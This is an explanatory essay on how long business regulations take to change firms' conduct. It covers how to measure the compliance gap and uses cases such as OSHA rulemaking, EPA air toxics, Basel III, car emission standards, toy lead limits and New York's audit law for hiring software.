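# How long laws take to change what firms do, and what shortens the delay

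## What the gap is and how it is measured

Laws that regulate business rarely change what firms do on the day they pass. An agency often has to write detailed rules first, and firms get time to prepare. Some firms then change, some only produce the paperwork, and some carry on as before until a regulator takes action against them. The compliance gap is the time from a law's enactment until a stated share of the firms it covers has changed its conduct. Legal scholars call a wider version of this problem the implementation gap. *The Implementation Gap*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes it as the difference between what rules require and what happens in practice. Regulators widen this gap when they miss statutory deadlines.

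The delay is hard to measure because any figure depends on when the count starts and what kind of change ends it. Two people can measure the same law honestly and get figures that differ by years.

### The dates in a law's life

Enactment is the date a legislature adopts a statute or a head of state signs it. Many statutes leave the detail to an agency, which consults on a draft and then publishes a final rule, the text firms will have to follow. Other statutes are detailed enough not to need one.

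The application date is the date from which the duty legally binds firms. It often falls later than the date on which the text becomes law, and the official terms for the two are easy to confuse. In the United States, the Office of the Federal Register's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2018) reserves "effective date" for the day a rule amends the federal code, and "compliance date" or "applicability date" for the day people must obey it. Agencies must give an effective date for any rule that amends the code, but the Office does not require a compliance date. Effective dates tend to come soon after publication. *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10*, a list kept by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), gives 30 days as the usual interval. Anyone who mistakes the effective date for the binding date may therefore start measuring the gap too early.

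European Union law makes the same distinction under other names. A regulation commonly enters into force 20 days after publication, which gives it legal existence, but it creates enforceable rights and duties only from its date of applicability. EASA's *What is the difference between 'entry into force' and 'date of applicability'*, a note from the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that legislators leave this interval so that firms and authorities can prepare their systems and procedures. The European Commission's *What to consider when legislation has been revised*, written for makers of energy-using products, adds that manufacturers need time to adjust without disrupting production and sales. Until the interval ends, they may keep selling goods made to the old standard.

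So a firm that changes nothing before the application date breaks no law. Part of the compliance gap is time that legislators and regulators have used or granted, and only the rest is lateness by firms. One statute can also have many application dates. Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, they run from February 2025 to August 2028. For a law like that, it makes more sense to measure the gap separately for each duty than as a single number.

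The enforcement date is the date from which a regulator may investigate and punish breaches. It is usually the same as the application date, but not always. Providers of the most advanced AI models had duties under the AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the power to enforce those duties began a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

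The last event is the first enforcement action, meaning the first formal step against a named firm under the law, such as a notice, an order, a prosecution or a fine. These actions differ a good deal in severity, and some cases are borderline. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a request is a formal step but involves no allegation of a breach. The date of a first enforcement action is therefore of little use unless the kind of action is given with it.

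### Documents, conduct and outcomes

A law can change a firm's documents, its conduct, or conditions outside the firm. Compliance on paper means producing the document, notice or policy that the law requires. A conduct change is a change that the law causes in what a firm builds, sells, tests or refrains from doing. Outcomes are the conditions that legislators wanted to improve, such as the number of injuries or the amount of a pollutant in a river.

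Any of these can change without the others. Sociologists of organisations call this mismatch decoupling, and Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes two forms of it. In a gap between policy and practice, a firm has a policy but doesn't follow it. In a gap between means and ends, the firm follows its policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal. Bromley and Powell argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the first gap, and that the second is more common and more consequential. The OECD makes a related distinction in its framework for evaluating regulation after adoption, which has separate tests for process, output and outcome.

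Some laws require firms only to publish a document. A firm that publishes it has fully complied, even if its engineers and salespeople work exactly as before. Whether such a law has worked depends on whether legislators wanted the document itself or expected it to change what firms do.

### One invented law, several lags

Suppose a country passes a disclosure law that requires 100 makers of pans to test every line they sell for lead and publish the results. None of them tests for lead when the law passes. The regulator issues the final rule, with the test method and the reporting form, in month 18. The duty applies from month 30, and the regulator may punish breaches from the same day. It imposes its first fine in month 54.

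| Month | Event | Firms that have published a statement | Firms that test their pans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enactment | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | Final rule | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | Application date | 50 | 20 |
| 54 | First fine | 80 | 50 |
| 78 | Two years after the fine | 95 | 80 |

On the application date, fifty firms have a statement on their websites, but only twenty have tested anything. The other thirty complied only on paper, copying figures from their suppliers' old certificates.

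The lag can be calculated correctly in several ways, depending on which events mark its start and end. The regulator could report 12 months, because half of the firms had published a statement a year after the final rule. A journalist who counts from enactment gets 30 months for the same event. A researcher who counts from enactment until half of the firms test their pans gets 54 months. A trade association could report zero, because half of its members had a statement up on the day the duty began.

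Only the researcher's 54 months is a compliance gap, because it runs from enactment to when firms change what they do. Even that figure should be reported with the share of firms it covers, because the gap is 30 months for a fifth of the firms and 78 months for four fifths.

Of the 54 months, the regulator spent 18 writing the rule, firms had 12 to prepare, and another 24 passed after the duty began before half of the firms were testing. Heavier fines might shorten the last 24 months, but they could do much less about the first 30, when no firm was in breach.

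The first fine also happened to come in month 54. Its date measures how long the regulator took to punish someone. It doesn't show when the law began to affect firms, because half of them were already testing by then.

### Why an average misleads

The average delay across firms is misleading when some firms never comply, because a firm that has not complied has no compliance date to include.

The problem is common. *Building Better Compliance*, by the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese, describes an exercise in which the US Environmental Protection Agency picked one important rule each on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste, and inspected several hundred randomly chosen facilities. About 35% of the facilities broke the hazardous waste rule, and a little over 60% broke the water pollution rule. One round of inspections cannot show how many of those facilities would have complied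 eventually. But with violation rates that high, a measure that needs a compliance date for every firm will rarely be usable.

Leaving out the firms that have not complied makes the problem worse, because a weaker law can then look faster. If each pan maker began testing in the month when it is first counted in the table, the eighty firms testing by month 78 took 56 months on average. Under a weaker law that never got the last thirty of those firms to start, only fifty would test, and their average would be 43 months, about a year less, because the slowest firms would not be counted. Treating the holdouts as if they complied on the last day of the study does not solve the problem, because the average then depends on when the study ends. With twenty holdouts, it is 61 months if the study stops at month 78, and 69 months if it runs to month 120 and no more firms start testing.

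Medical statisticians have long had the same problem when they measure the time until a patient dies or relapses, because some patients have done neither when a study ends. They call these cases censored. Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010) note in *Censoring in Clinical Trials* that the routine methods of calculating an average survival time don't work with censored cases. Statisticians usually use the median instead, which Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha (2020) define in *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* as the time by which the event has occurred in half of the participants. They can find it without knowing every participant's time. The median for the pan makers is 54 months, whatever the twenty holdouts do later.

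But the median can miss differences between laws. It is 54 months under both the first law and the weaker one, because the fiftieth firm complies in the same month under both and compliance differs only afterwards. And if fewer than half of the firms ever comply, there is no median. The share of firms complying by a given date avoids both problems. At month 78, it is 80% under the first law and 50% under the weaker one. The most informative summary is the whole curve of that share over time, with the median read off it where one exists.

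Firms also close, merge or shrink below a law's threshold before anyone learns whether they would have complied. The Kaplan–Meier method, which *Survival Analysis Part I* sets out for patients, deals with this by counting each subject for as long as it remains under observation. Let S be the share that has not yet complied, n the number of firms still under observation and not yet complying just before a given date, and d the number that comply on that date. Then

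S(now) = S(before) × (1 − d/n).

Suppose twenty of the eighty pan makers not yet testing at month 30 go out of business before month 54, and thirty of the remaining sixty then start testing. The share not testing falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 30/60) = 0.4, so the estimate of compliance is 60%. Dividing the fifty testing firms by the original hundred would give 50%, and dividing them by the eighty survivors would give 62.5%.

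The method assumes that the firms that left would have behaved like those that stayed. This is less safe to assume for firms than for patients who move away, because some firms leave a market to avoid the law. Withdrawing a product for that reason is itself a change in conduct, and an analyst has to decide whether to count it. Firms can also relapse. A company that tests in month 54 may have stopped by month 78, and a curve built from the date of first compliance would not show this. Detecting relapses requires repeated checks on the same firms.

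### From rule to firm to outcome

All of these measures record when firms changed, but not whether the law made them change. Coglianese offers a simple model of how successful regulation works. A government adopts rules and enforces them. The rules and the risk of a penalty change what firms do, which then improves conditions in the world. Compliance is the middle step, a "bridge" between the rule and the outcome. Where a rule prohibits the harm itself, as a ban on fraud does, compliance is the outcome.

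Regulators and journalists tend to count what happens at the start of this chain, such as rules issued, audits carried out and fines imposed, because those numbers are easy to get. Coglianese calls this bean counting. These counts don't show whether firms comply, since a year without enforcement actions could mean that every firm obeys the law, or that none does and nobody is checking.

Outcomes alone can also mislead. American air has become much cleaner over the past fifty years, and the Environmental Protection Agency has long suggested that its rules are the reason. But much polluting industry moved abroad in the same period, where labour was cheaper, and Coglianese argues that some of the improvement, perhaps a substantial part, would have happened without the rules. A rule can also appear to have failed because conditions got worse, when they would have been worse still without it.

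An evaluator needs to estimate what firms would have done with no law, or with a different one. An essay in The Regulatory Review ranks randomised experiments as the best way to do this, followed by statistical studies that try to isolate the law's effect, and then matched case studies. Governments seldom assign laws to firms at random, so evaluators mostly have to use the weaker methods.

The pan makers show how easily the weaker methods can mislead. Thirty firms began testing in the two years before the first fine and another thirty in the two years after it, so a simple count suggests the fine had no effect. But 80 firms had yet to start at month 30, and only 50 at month 54, when the fine was issued. The share of remaining firms that began testing therefore rose from 38% to 60%. The fine may have caused this rise, but the figures would be the same if a large retailer had begun to refuse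 untested pans in month 55.

Three main features of laws may explain why some gaps are short, namely specificity, enforcement and procedural mandates. Specificity is how exactly a law sets out in advance what must be done, by whom and by when. Firms may move sooner when there is little left to interpret or dispute. Enforcement may shorten the gap by correcting the firm that the regulator punishes and by influencing how other firms behave, which is called general deterrence. Procedural mandates require firms to follow a process such as an audit, certification, continuous monitoring or approval before sale. They belong to the approach that Coglianese and Lazer named in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) for its focus on how firms manage themselves.

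These features often occur together. A law that requires approval before sale usually also specifies what an applicant must file, and it lets the regulator keep a product off the market without first proving a breach. If firms comply quickly under such a law, any of the three features could be the cause.

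## The years before a rule binds

In the pan example, 30 of the 54 months passed before any firm could break the law. This stage often lasts much longer with real laws because agencies write rules slowly. Some firms change before the rule is final, some spend the time trying to get it weakened or postponed, and a few do both.

### How long agencies take

Workplace safety in the United States is an extreme case. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. On average, OSHA took seven years and nine months from its first public notice of a project to a final rule. The quickest standard, an update of limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, took 15 months, and a court later struck it down. The standard for scaffolds on building sites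 took 19 years.

Even this average probably understates the delay because it leaves out the standards that OSHA hadn't finished, just as an average over firms that complied leaves out those that hadn't. OSHA had been working on a silica standard since 1997, for example, and still hadn't finished it when GAO reported in 2012.

OSHA's standards take years partly because courts require the agency to show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology to meet a standard and can afford it. Much of the evidence comes from worksites that staff can visit only if the employer agrees, and an industry survey takes at least a year to design and get approved by the White House budget office. Officials and outside experts told GAO that new procedural requirements since 1980, changes of priority and strict review by the courts had all slowed the agency. But procedure can't be the whole explanation.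 The average time rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s even though Congress had added requirements in 1996 and 2000.

Most agencies are faster than the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Across the US government, a rule with large economic effects takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on an agency's agenda, according to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes almost four years. *Responding to Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hendricks, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2016) found an average of 313 days at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, but that covers only the time from proposal to final rule. OSHA takes 39 months for that stage alone.

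Nobody has good evidence on which causes of delay matter most. Formal review by the White House took up only about 6% of the total time for the large rules that Legal Planet looked at. Agencies may lose more time preparing for that review, which that figure doesn't include.

### Thirteen years for a clawback policy

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of July 2010, required the SEC to make listed companies claw back, or recover, bonuses paid to executives on the basis of incorrect accounts. The SEC first had to write a rule for the stock exchanges, the exchanges then had to write standards for companies, and each company then had to write a policy.

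| Date | Step | Months since enactment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Enactment | 0 |
| July 2015 | SEC proposes a rule | 60 |
| October 2021 | SEC reopens the proposal for comment | 135 |
| October 2022 | SEC adopts the final rule | 147 |
| June 2023 | SEC approves the exchanges' standards | 155 |
| October 2023 | The standards take effect | 158 |
| December 2023 | Companies must have a policy | 160 |

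The SEC took the first 147 of these 160 months to issue its final rule. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2022) described the proposal as dormant from 2015 to 2021 and noted that the final rule largely follows it, so difficult drafting doesn't explain the wait. Companies had 60 days to comply from the date the listing standards took effect, which put their deadline at 1 December 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Approves Dodd-Frank Clawback Listing Standards with October 2, 2023 Effective Date* (2023).

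Many companies had adopted their own policies by then. Sidley's *Corporate Governance Update* (2022), citing an SEC staff memo, reports that the number disclosing one rose from 1,116 (23% of public companies) in the SEC's 2015 proposal to 2,451 (46%) in 2021. A count of policies could therefore suggest that almost half of public companies had complied before the rule existed.

Most of those policies would not have satisfied the rule. The SEC's final rule, *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), cites a study of 1,123 voluntary policies from 2014 and 2015, of which only 43 were comparable to what the agency had proposed. The rule makes companies recover the money whether or not the executive did anything wrong, while many voluntary policies applied only to misconduct. It also covers former executives, but only 13% of the policies in a sample of large companies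 did. The pending rule may have prompted some companies to adopt policies, but pressure from investors could have done so too. A company also puts a clawback policy into practice only when it has to correct its accounts and asks an executive for the money.

### Toxic air before and after 1990

Congress set no deadline for the clawback rule. Twenty years earlier it had tried much harder to hurry an agency.

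The Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to identify each toxic air pollutant that posed an unacceptable risk to health, and then limit its emissions. In twenty years EPA set standards for seven pollutants, according to GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006), and many of those standards were litigated for years. In 1990 Congress rewrote the programme and listed the pollutants itself, so EPA no longer had to show that each one was dangerous enough to regulate. The statute named 190 pollutants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*, but one of them, hydrogen sulfide, was included through a clerical error that Congress corrected a year later. EPA's *Initial List of Hazardous Air Pollutants with Modifications* gives the original number as 189.

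Congress also changed how EPA set limits, telling it to start from what good plants already achieved and address the remaining risk later. An existing large plant had to do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12% in its category, and a new one had to match the best-controlled similar plant. EPA sorted the sources of these pollutants into 174 categories, such as coke ovens. It had to issue standards for 40 of them within two years, a quarter within four, half within seven, and all by 15 November 2000.

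If EPA was more than 18 months late with a scheduled standard, every large plant in the category it covered had to apply to its state for a permit, and the state had to work out limits for each plant individually. This provision became known as the hammer.

EPA still missed the last hammer date, in May 2002, with no final standards for 56 categories. A month earlier, it had issued a rule that let plants file a basic form on time and gave them two more years for the detailed part of the application. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. According to Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006), EPA finished in February 2004, four years behind schedule and three months before the extended date, with 96 rules that covered 174 types of facility. Ninety-six rules in 14 years is far faster than standards for seven pollutants in 20 years, though the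 comparison is rough because each rule covers an industry and each standard covers a pollutant.

The same statute introduced the list, the deadline and the default, so their effects are hard to separate. Smaller sources such as dry cleaners offer a partial comparison, because they came under the same 1990 programme but the default applied only to large plants. Earthjustice's *Government Report Finds EPA Fails In Protecting Against Toxic Air Pollution* gives the same final deadline of November 2000 for the small-source standards. GAO found that by 2006 EPA had issued 16 of the 70 standards it owed for these sources.

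So a list and a deadline were not enough to get the work done. The hammer may not explain the difference, because EPA officials also believed that large plants posed the greatest risks and put them first. Money was also short, with the programme's share of EPA's clean air budget falling from 18% in 2003 to 12% in 2005. But the law let EPA use a looser technology test for small sources, which should have made those standards easier to write.

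Of the 338 Clean Air Act requirements due before April 2005, EPA completed 256 late, 94 of them by more than two years, according to an earlier GAO report, *Clean Air Act*. But a missed deadline gives outsiders grounds to sue. Senior EPA officials told GAO that groups suing over missed deadlines largely set the agenda for toxic air, and by 2006 the agency was under a court order to issue standards for small sources. The effect of such a deadline probably depends a good deal on whether someone is willing to sue to enforce it.

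OSHA standards also took less time when Congress or a court had set a timetable. The nine standards with timetables took about 55 months on average. The average for all 58 standards was 93 months, which implies about 100 for the other 49. Some of that difference has other causes. Congress exempted OSHA from some of the usual procedure for at least three of the nine, and it may have chosen subjects on which the agency could move quickly.

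The hammer put as much pressure on industry as on EPA. Without a standard, each plant would have had to work out its own requirements, at a cost businesses estimated at $10,000 to $50,000. So although firms often gain when an agency is slow, large plants had a reason to want EPA to finish. In July 2002 EPA still had 46 categories left, and it dealt with them in about 19 months. That looks like a response to the hammer, though EPA was also under pressure from the Sierra Club's lawsuit at the time.

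The list and the technology test probably explain most of the jump after 1990, because they removed the arguments about risk that had delayed standards for the previous twenty years. The hammer may explain why EPA finished the standards for large plants while most of those for small sources were still missing. These explanations cover only how fast EPA wrote rules, and GAO found that the agency had no reliable data on how much the standards had reduced health risks.

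### Firms that move early

Firms can know about a rule years before it binds. Economists have usually assumed that firms lobby first and change once they know what the rule will require. Hendricks and colleagues tested this assumption on Basel III, the international rules on bank capital that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

Hendricks and colleagues studied one narrow provision. Many American banks own mortgage servicing rights, which entitle them to a fee for collecting payments on loans that somebody else holds. The December 2009 proposal, with a later revision, would have required banks to hold more capital against these rights and capped the rights at 10% of a bank's core capital. Of the 166 banks in the sample, 16 were above the cap, including Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. Those 16 had more reason to react than the rest, so the researchers compared how the two groups changed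 over time. The groups had followed similar trends before the proposal.

Banks above the cap were an estimated 32 percentage points more likely to send regulators a letter against the provision. But they were also changing their business in 2010, before the international committee had settled the text and more than two years before the Federal Reserve approved an American rule. They made fewer loans for resale, serviced fewer loans for others, and put lower values on the servicing rights they kept. The gap between them and banks below the cap widened as the rule came closer, so the early response was only partial.

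The values are partly a matter of judgement because these rights rarely have a clear market price, so a bank could get closer to the cap by changing an estimate in its accounts without changing its business. The 2016 draft described all these responses as simultaneous. The published version, *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues, 2023), found that lobbying and accounting changes came first and changes to the business followed, all before the rule was final. That order makes sense for a bank unsure of the outcome, because it can revise an estimate more easily than it can buy back a portfolio it has sold.

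Other evidence on the same reform is mixed. Fritsch and Siedlarek (2022), in *How Do Banks Respond to Capital Regulation?*, studied American banks with less than $50 billion in assets. Those above $10 billion adjusted their capital before regulators published the specific American rules, while smaller banks did not respond to the change in measured capital. Both groups responded to the treatment of servicing rights only after those rules were published, apparently because they had not expected it to be so severe.

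Size may explain the difference. The 16 banks above the cap included several of the country's largest, which could be fairly sure that Basel III would apply to them, and Hendricks and colleagues found that banks moved sooner when they were surer of this. In both studies, banks reacted before the rules came into force, so a researcher who measured only from the application date would miss much of the change.

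A simple calculation shows why doubt matters so much. Suppose a change costs a firm C, leaving it to the last minute costs an extra R, and the firm thinks the rule will bind on time with probability p. Changing now costs C for certain. Waiting costs p × (C + R) on average, if the change is worth nothing to the firm without the rule. Moving early is therefore cheaper when

p > C / (C + R).

If a change costs $10 million and rushing it would add $5 million, a firm should move early only if it thinks the chance of the rule taking effect on schedule is above two thirds. Lobbying can lower that chance. Past postponements, such as the EU's decision to delay some duties under the AI Act, can also lower the firm's estimate because they may lead it to expect further delays.

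### The 1970 car standards

American carmakers had both a hard technical problem and a chance of getting the deadline moved. In 1970 Congress required a 90% cut in emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 1975, and the same cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. According to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls, legislators knew that the technology did not exist. They meant to force the industry to develop it.

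By 1975 carmakers had introduced the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. They had not met the original standards and no longer had to. According to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, regulators had set weaker interim limits in 1973 for 1975 model-year cars. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon standard to 1980 and the other two to 1981. It also relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. If 0.4 grams was a 90% cut, 1.0 grams was about a 75% cut.

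The law took about five years to put a new device, the catalytic converter, on cars, and ten or eleven to bring in the final standards, one of which had been much weakened by then. The converter was a real change in what firms built, so it would be wrong to date the industry's response to 1981.

It is harder to say whether carmakers needed the extra years. The law allowed the head of EPA to suspend the standards for one year if the industry could not meet them, and the agency held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to find out whether it could. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that a 1969 legal settlement had barred the companies from sharing research on emission controls, which left EPA short of information. The companies knew the most about their own progress, and they could gain another year by giving a pessimistic account of it.

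A firm may miss a deadline because it cannot comply or because it expects a postponement. Its earlier behavior should help distinguish the two, because a firm that is confident of a delay has little reason to pay for urgent research. In earlier work on patents, Lee and colleagues found that the 1970 law drove innovation in emission control, which counts against the view that the industry simply waited. The finding doesn't show that carmakers worked as fast as they could, and they fought the standards throughout.

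The same carmakers faced a similar demand over airbags at the same time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, ordered them to fit automatic protection for people in the front seats by July 1973 and for everyone by July 1974. They had an airbag system by 1973, but NHTSA changed course repeatedly and the programme fell short of its goals. David Gerard and Lester Lave argued in 2002 that credibility explained the difference. NHTSA could postpone its own standards, whereas EPA needed an act of Congress to delay its standards by more than a year, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting NHTSA.

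Lee and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation. After the first version of a device existed, making one that worked in every car took much more work, which depended on suppliers as well as carmakers. Their objection is fair, and it limits what the comparison can prove about credibility. Even without it, I would conclude that nobody could have met the standards in 1970, and that by the mid-1970s the companies' real technical difficulties had become hard to distinguish from their bargaining.

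### Whether delay can pay for itself

Some economists defend slow regulation. *Towards an efficiency interpretation of regulatory implementation lags* (1996) considers an agency that must tighten a pollution standard as technology improves but can choose when. In its model, longer lags encourage the regulated industry to do more research and discourage outside developers. This is plausibly because a firm has little reason to invent a cleaner process if the regulator will immediately use it to impose a stricter limit, while an outside developer earns nothing until the new standard creates customers. The best lag depends on which is more likely to produce the invention, so a slow agency is not necessarily incompetent or under the industry's influence.

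The car case only partly fits this argument. Congress set the standard before the invention, so carmakers could not avoid a stricter limit by inventing nothing. The original law gave them five years, which left time for the research that produced the catalytic converter. Firms knew about this period from the start and could plan around it, as smaller companies could when US regulators gave them later dates under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. By contrast, carmakers could win the postponements of the 1970s by arguing that they were not ready. Those postponements also made suppliers of better controls wait longer before they could sell to the whole industry, and for nitrogen oxides the extra time ended in a weaker limit.

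This argument is weaker for the other delays. Standards for existing large sources of toxic air pollution started from what the cleanest plants were already doing, so most of the plants that benefited from EPA's delay did not need to wait for new technology. Clawback policies required no new technology.

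## Specific rules and general standards

Before a rule becomes binding, agencies spend much of their time deciding exactly what firms will have to do. A legislature can skip most of that work by passing a general duty and letting regulators and courts settle its meaning later. Legal scholars call detailed laws rules and general ones standards. What a rule requires is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 miles an hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, courts decide much of what the law requires afterwards, when they judge particular drivers. "Rule" has a narrower meaning here than in "final rule", because an agency's final rule may contain standards.

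Most laws mix specific rules and general standards. A law might require pan makers to publish a statement by 1 March, which is a rule, and to take reasonable care to keep lead out of their pans, which is a standard. So it matters which parts of a law are specific, as well as how specific the law is overall.

### What a rule costs and what it saves

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of specific rules and general standards. A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, because every firm has to work out what it probably requires and a court has to do the same again in each dispute.

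The better choice then depends on how often people will have to apply the law. Let D be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the saving each time a firm or court applies it, and N the number of times that happens. The rule is cheaper overall when

N × s > D.

Suppose a limit of 100 parts per million of lead in pans costs $2 million more to write than a ban on "dangerous amounts" of lead, but saves $5,000 in legal and technical advice for each line of pans. The limit is worth writing if there are more than 400 lines. If each maker sells five lines, the limit saves a net $500,000 with 100 makers but has a net cost of $1.25 million with 30.

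Rules are not necessarily cruder than standards, although a common complaint is that they ban some harmless things and allow some harmful ones. Kaplow separated how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A rule can set different limits for frying pans and cake tins, and a court can apply a standard as bluntly as a fixed number.

Kaplow also argued that conduct is more likely to follow the law when people can find out cheaply what it requires. This is the main reason to expect specific laws to have shorter compliance gaps. A firm can start work as soon as it reads a precise limit, without waiting for guidance or the first court case. Inspectors, competitors and campaigners can recognise a breach, so the firm is more likely to be caught. Once caught, it can't easily argue that it read the law differently, which should make the case against it shorter.

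But precise rules also take time to write. If an agency takes five years to set a numerical limit and firms take another year to comply, a vague duty that changed their conduct within four years would have worked sooner. Legislators can avoid this delay by putting the details in the statute, as Congress did with its list of toxic air pollutants.

### Lead in children's products

Congress did the same for lead in toys. In 2007 American companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, enacted in August 2008, limited lead in the materials of products for children aged 12 and under to 600 parts per million after 6 months, 300 after 12 months and 100 after 36 months. These limits were written into the act, so no agency had to choose them first.

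For the last step, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces the act, could set a higher limit for products that could not feasibly meet 100 parts per million. In 2011 the commissioners decided by three votes to two that they had too little evidence to make such an exception, and CPSC confirmed that the limit would take effect on 14 August. Carmakers had won extra time in the 1970s by arguing that they were not ready, but under the lead law a lack of evidence counted against delay.

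The act also required makers and importers to have an independent laboratory test their products for lead, and to certify the results. This requirement was also precise, but CPSC repeatedly delayed enforcing it. CPSC first suspended enforcement for a year, with exceptions that included the metal parts of children's jewellery. It then extended the suspension to February 2011, according to CPSC. After several requests for more time, the commissioners extended it again to 31 December 2011, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2011). Makers of most products therefore did not have to show a lead test until more than 40 months after enactment.

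Most firms still had to obey the lead limits during the suspension, as CPSC (2011) reminded them. The commission also suspended enforcement of the limits for some products, including bicycles and small motor vehicles for young riders. The law had applied the same limit to almost every children's product, so it covered these vehicles even though few toddlers would ever chew them.

CPSC's *Global System of Toy Safety Works to Keep Kids Safe* gives the number of toy recalls in each fiscal year. Fiscal 2008 ended on September 30, about six weeks after enactment.

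| Fiscal year | All toy recalls | Recalls for lead | Recalls for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 172 | 19 | 153 |
| 2009 | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| 2010 | 46 | 3 | 43 |
| 2011 | 34 | 4 | 30 |
| 2012 | 38 | 3 | 35 |
| 2013 | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Recalls for lead fell from 19 to none, but something besides the numerical limits on lead was reducing recalls, because in the first year recalls for other reasons fell much faster, from 153 to 36. The change from 2009 to 2010 is better evidence for the limits, since lead recalls fell from 14 to 3 while other recalls rose slightly. The first two limits had come into force during fiscal 2009, and the commission was not yet enforcing most of the lead testing. This suggests the limits had some effect without the testing duty, although large retailers may have been demanding their own tests.

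The recall numbers are small, and CPSC's counts differ. An earlier CPSC release, *New data shows toy recalls declining toy injuries increasing*, gives nine lead recalls for 2009, which makes the later fall less steep. The commission was also stopping more unsafe toys at the ports, so some of the decline may have come from inspectors finding lead in toys before they reached shops and needed a recall.

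The toy recalls of 2007 also suggest that precision alone does not make firms comply. American law had limited lead in the paint on toys to 600 parts per million since 1978, and many of the recalled toys broke that limit. Their makers could look up the limit, and any competent laboratory could have tested the paint, but no law required them to test a toy before selling it.

### Who decides whether the law applies

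New York City's Local Law 144 is equally specific about what employers must do. It covers software that scores, ranks or selects job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The law took effect in July 2023, after two postponements.

Local Law 144 also specifies how to calculate the "impact ratio", which compares selection rates between groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio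 and still comply fully.

The law is much less clear about whom it covers. Under the city's definition, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and only they know how much weight their managers give the scores. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* notes that employers can properly say the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role.

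For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. Including a few additions from a follow-up survey, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

About 5% of the 391 employers had published an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of them the law covered. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell a firm in breach from a firm with no duty. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them,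 which was probably true for some.

Employers also had a reason not to publish. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone suing for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers keeping bad results private but doesn't prove that they did.

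More audits appeared over time, but not many. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had an audit they could find. An industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but such software doesn't always score people, so this figure doesn't show how many companies needed an audit either.

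The compliance gap for Local Law 144 therefore cannot be calculated, since it requires a share of the covered firms. The same uncertainty hides some real changes. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. It had changed its conduct because of the law, but its website would look the same as that of an employer that had ignored the law. Doubt can also lead cautious firms to do more than the law requires. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

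Weak enforcement is the obvious alternative explanation for the small number of audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". When auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

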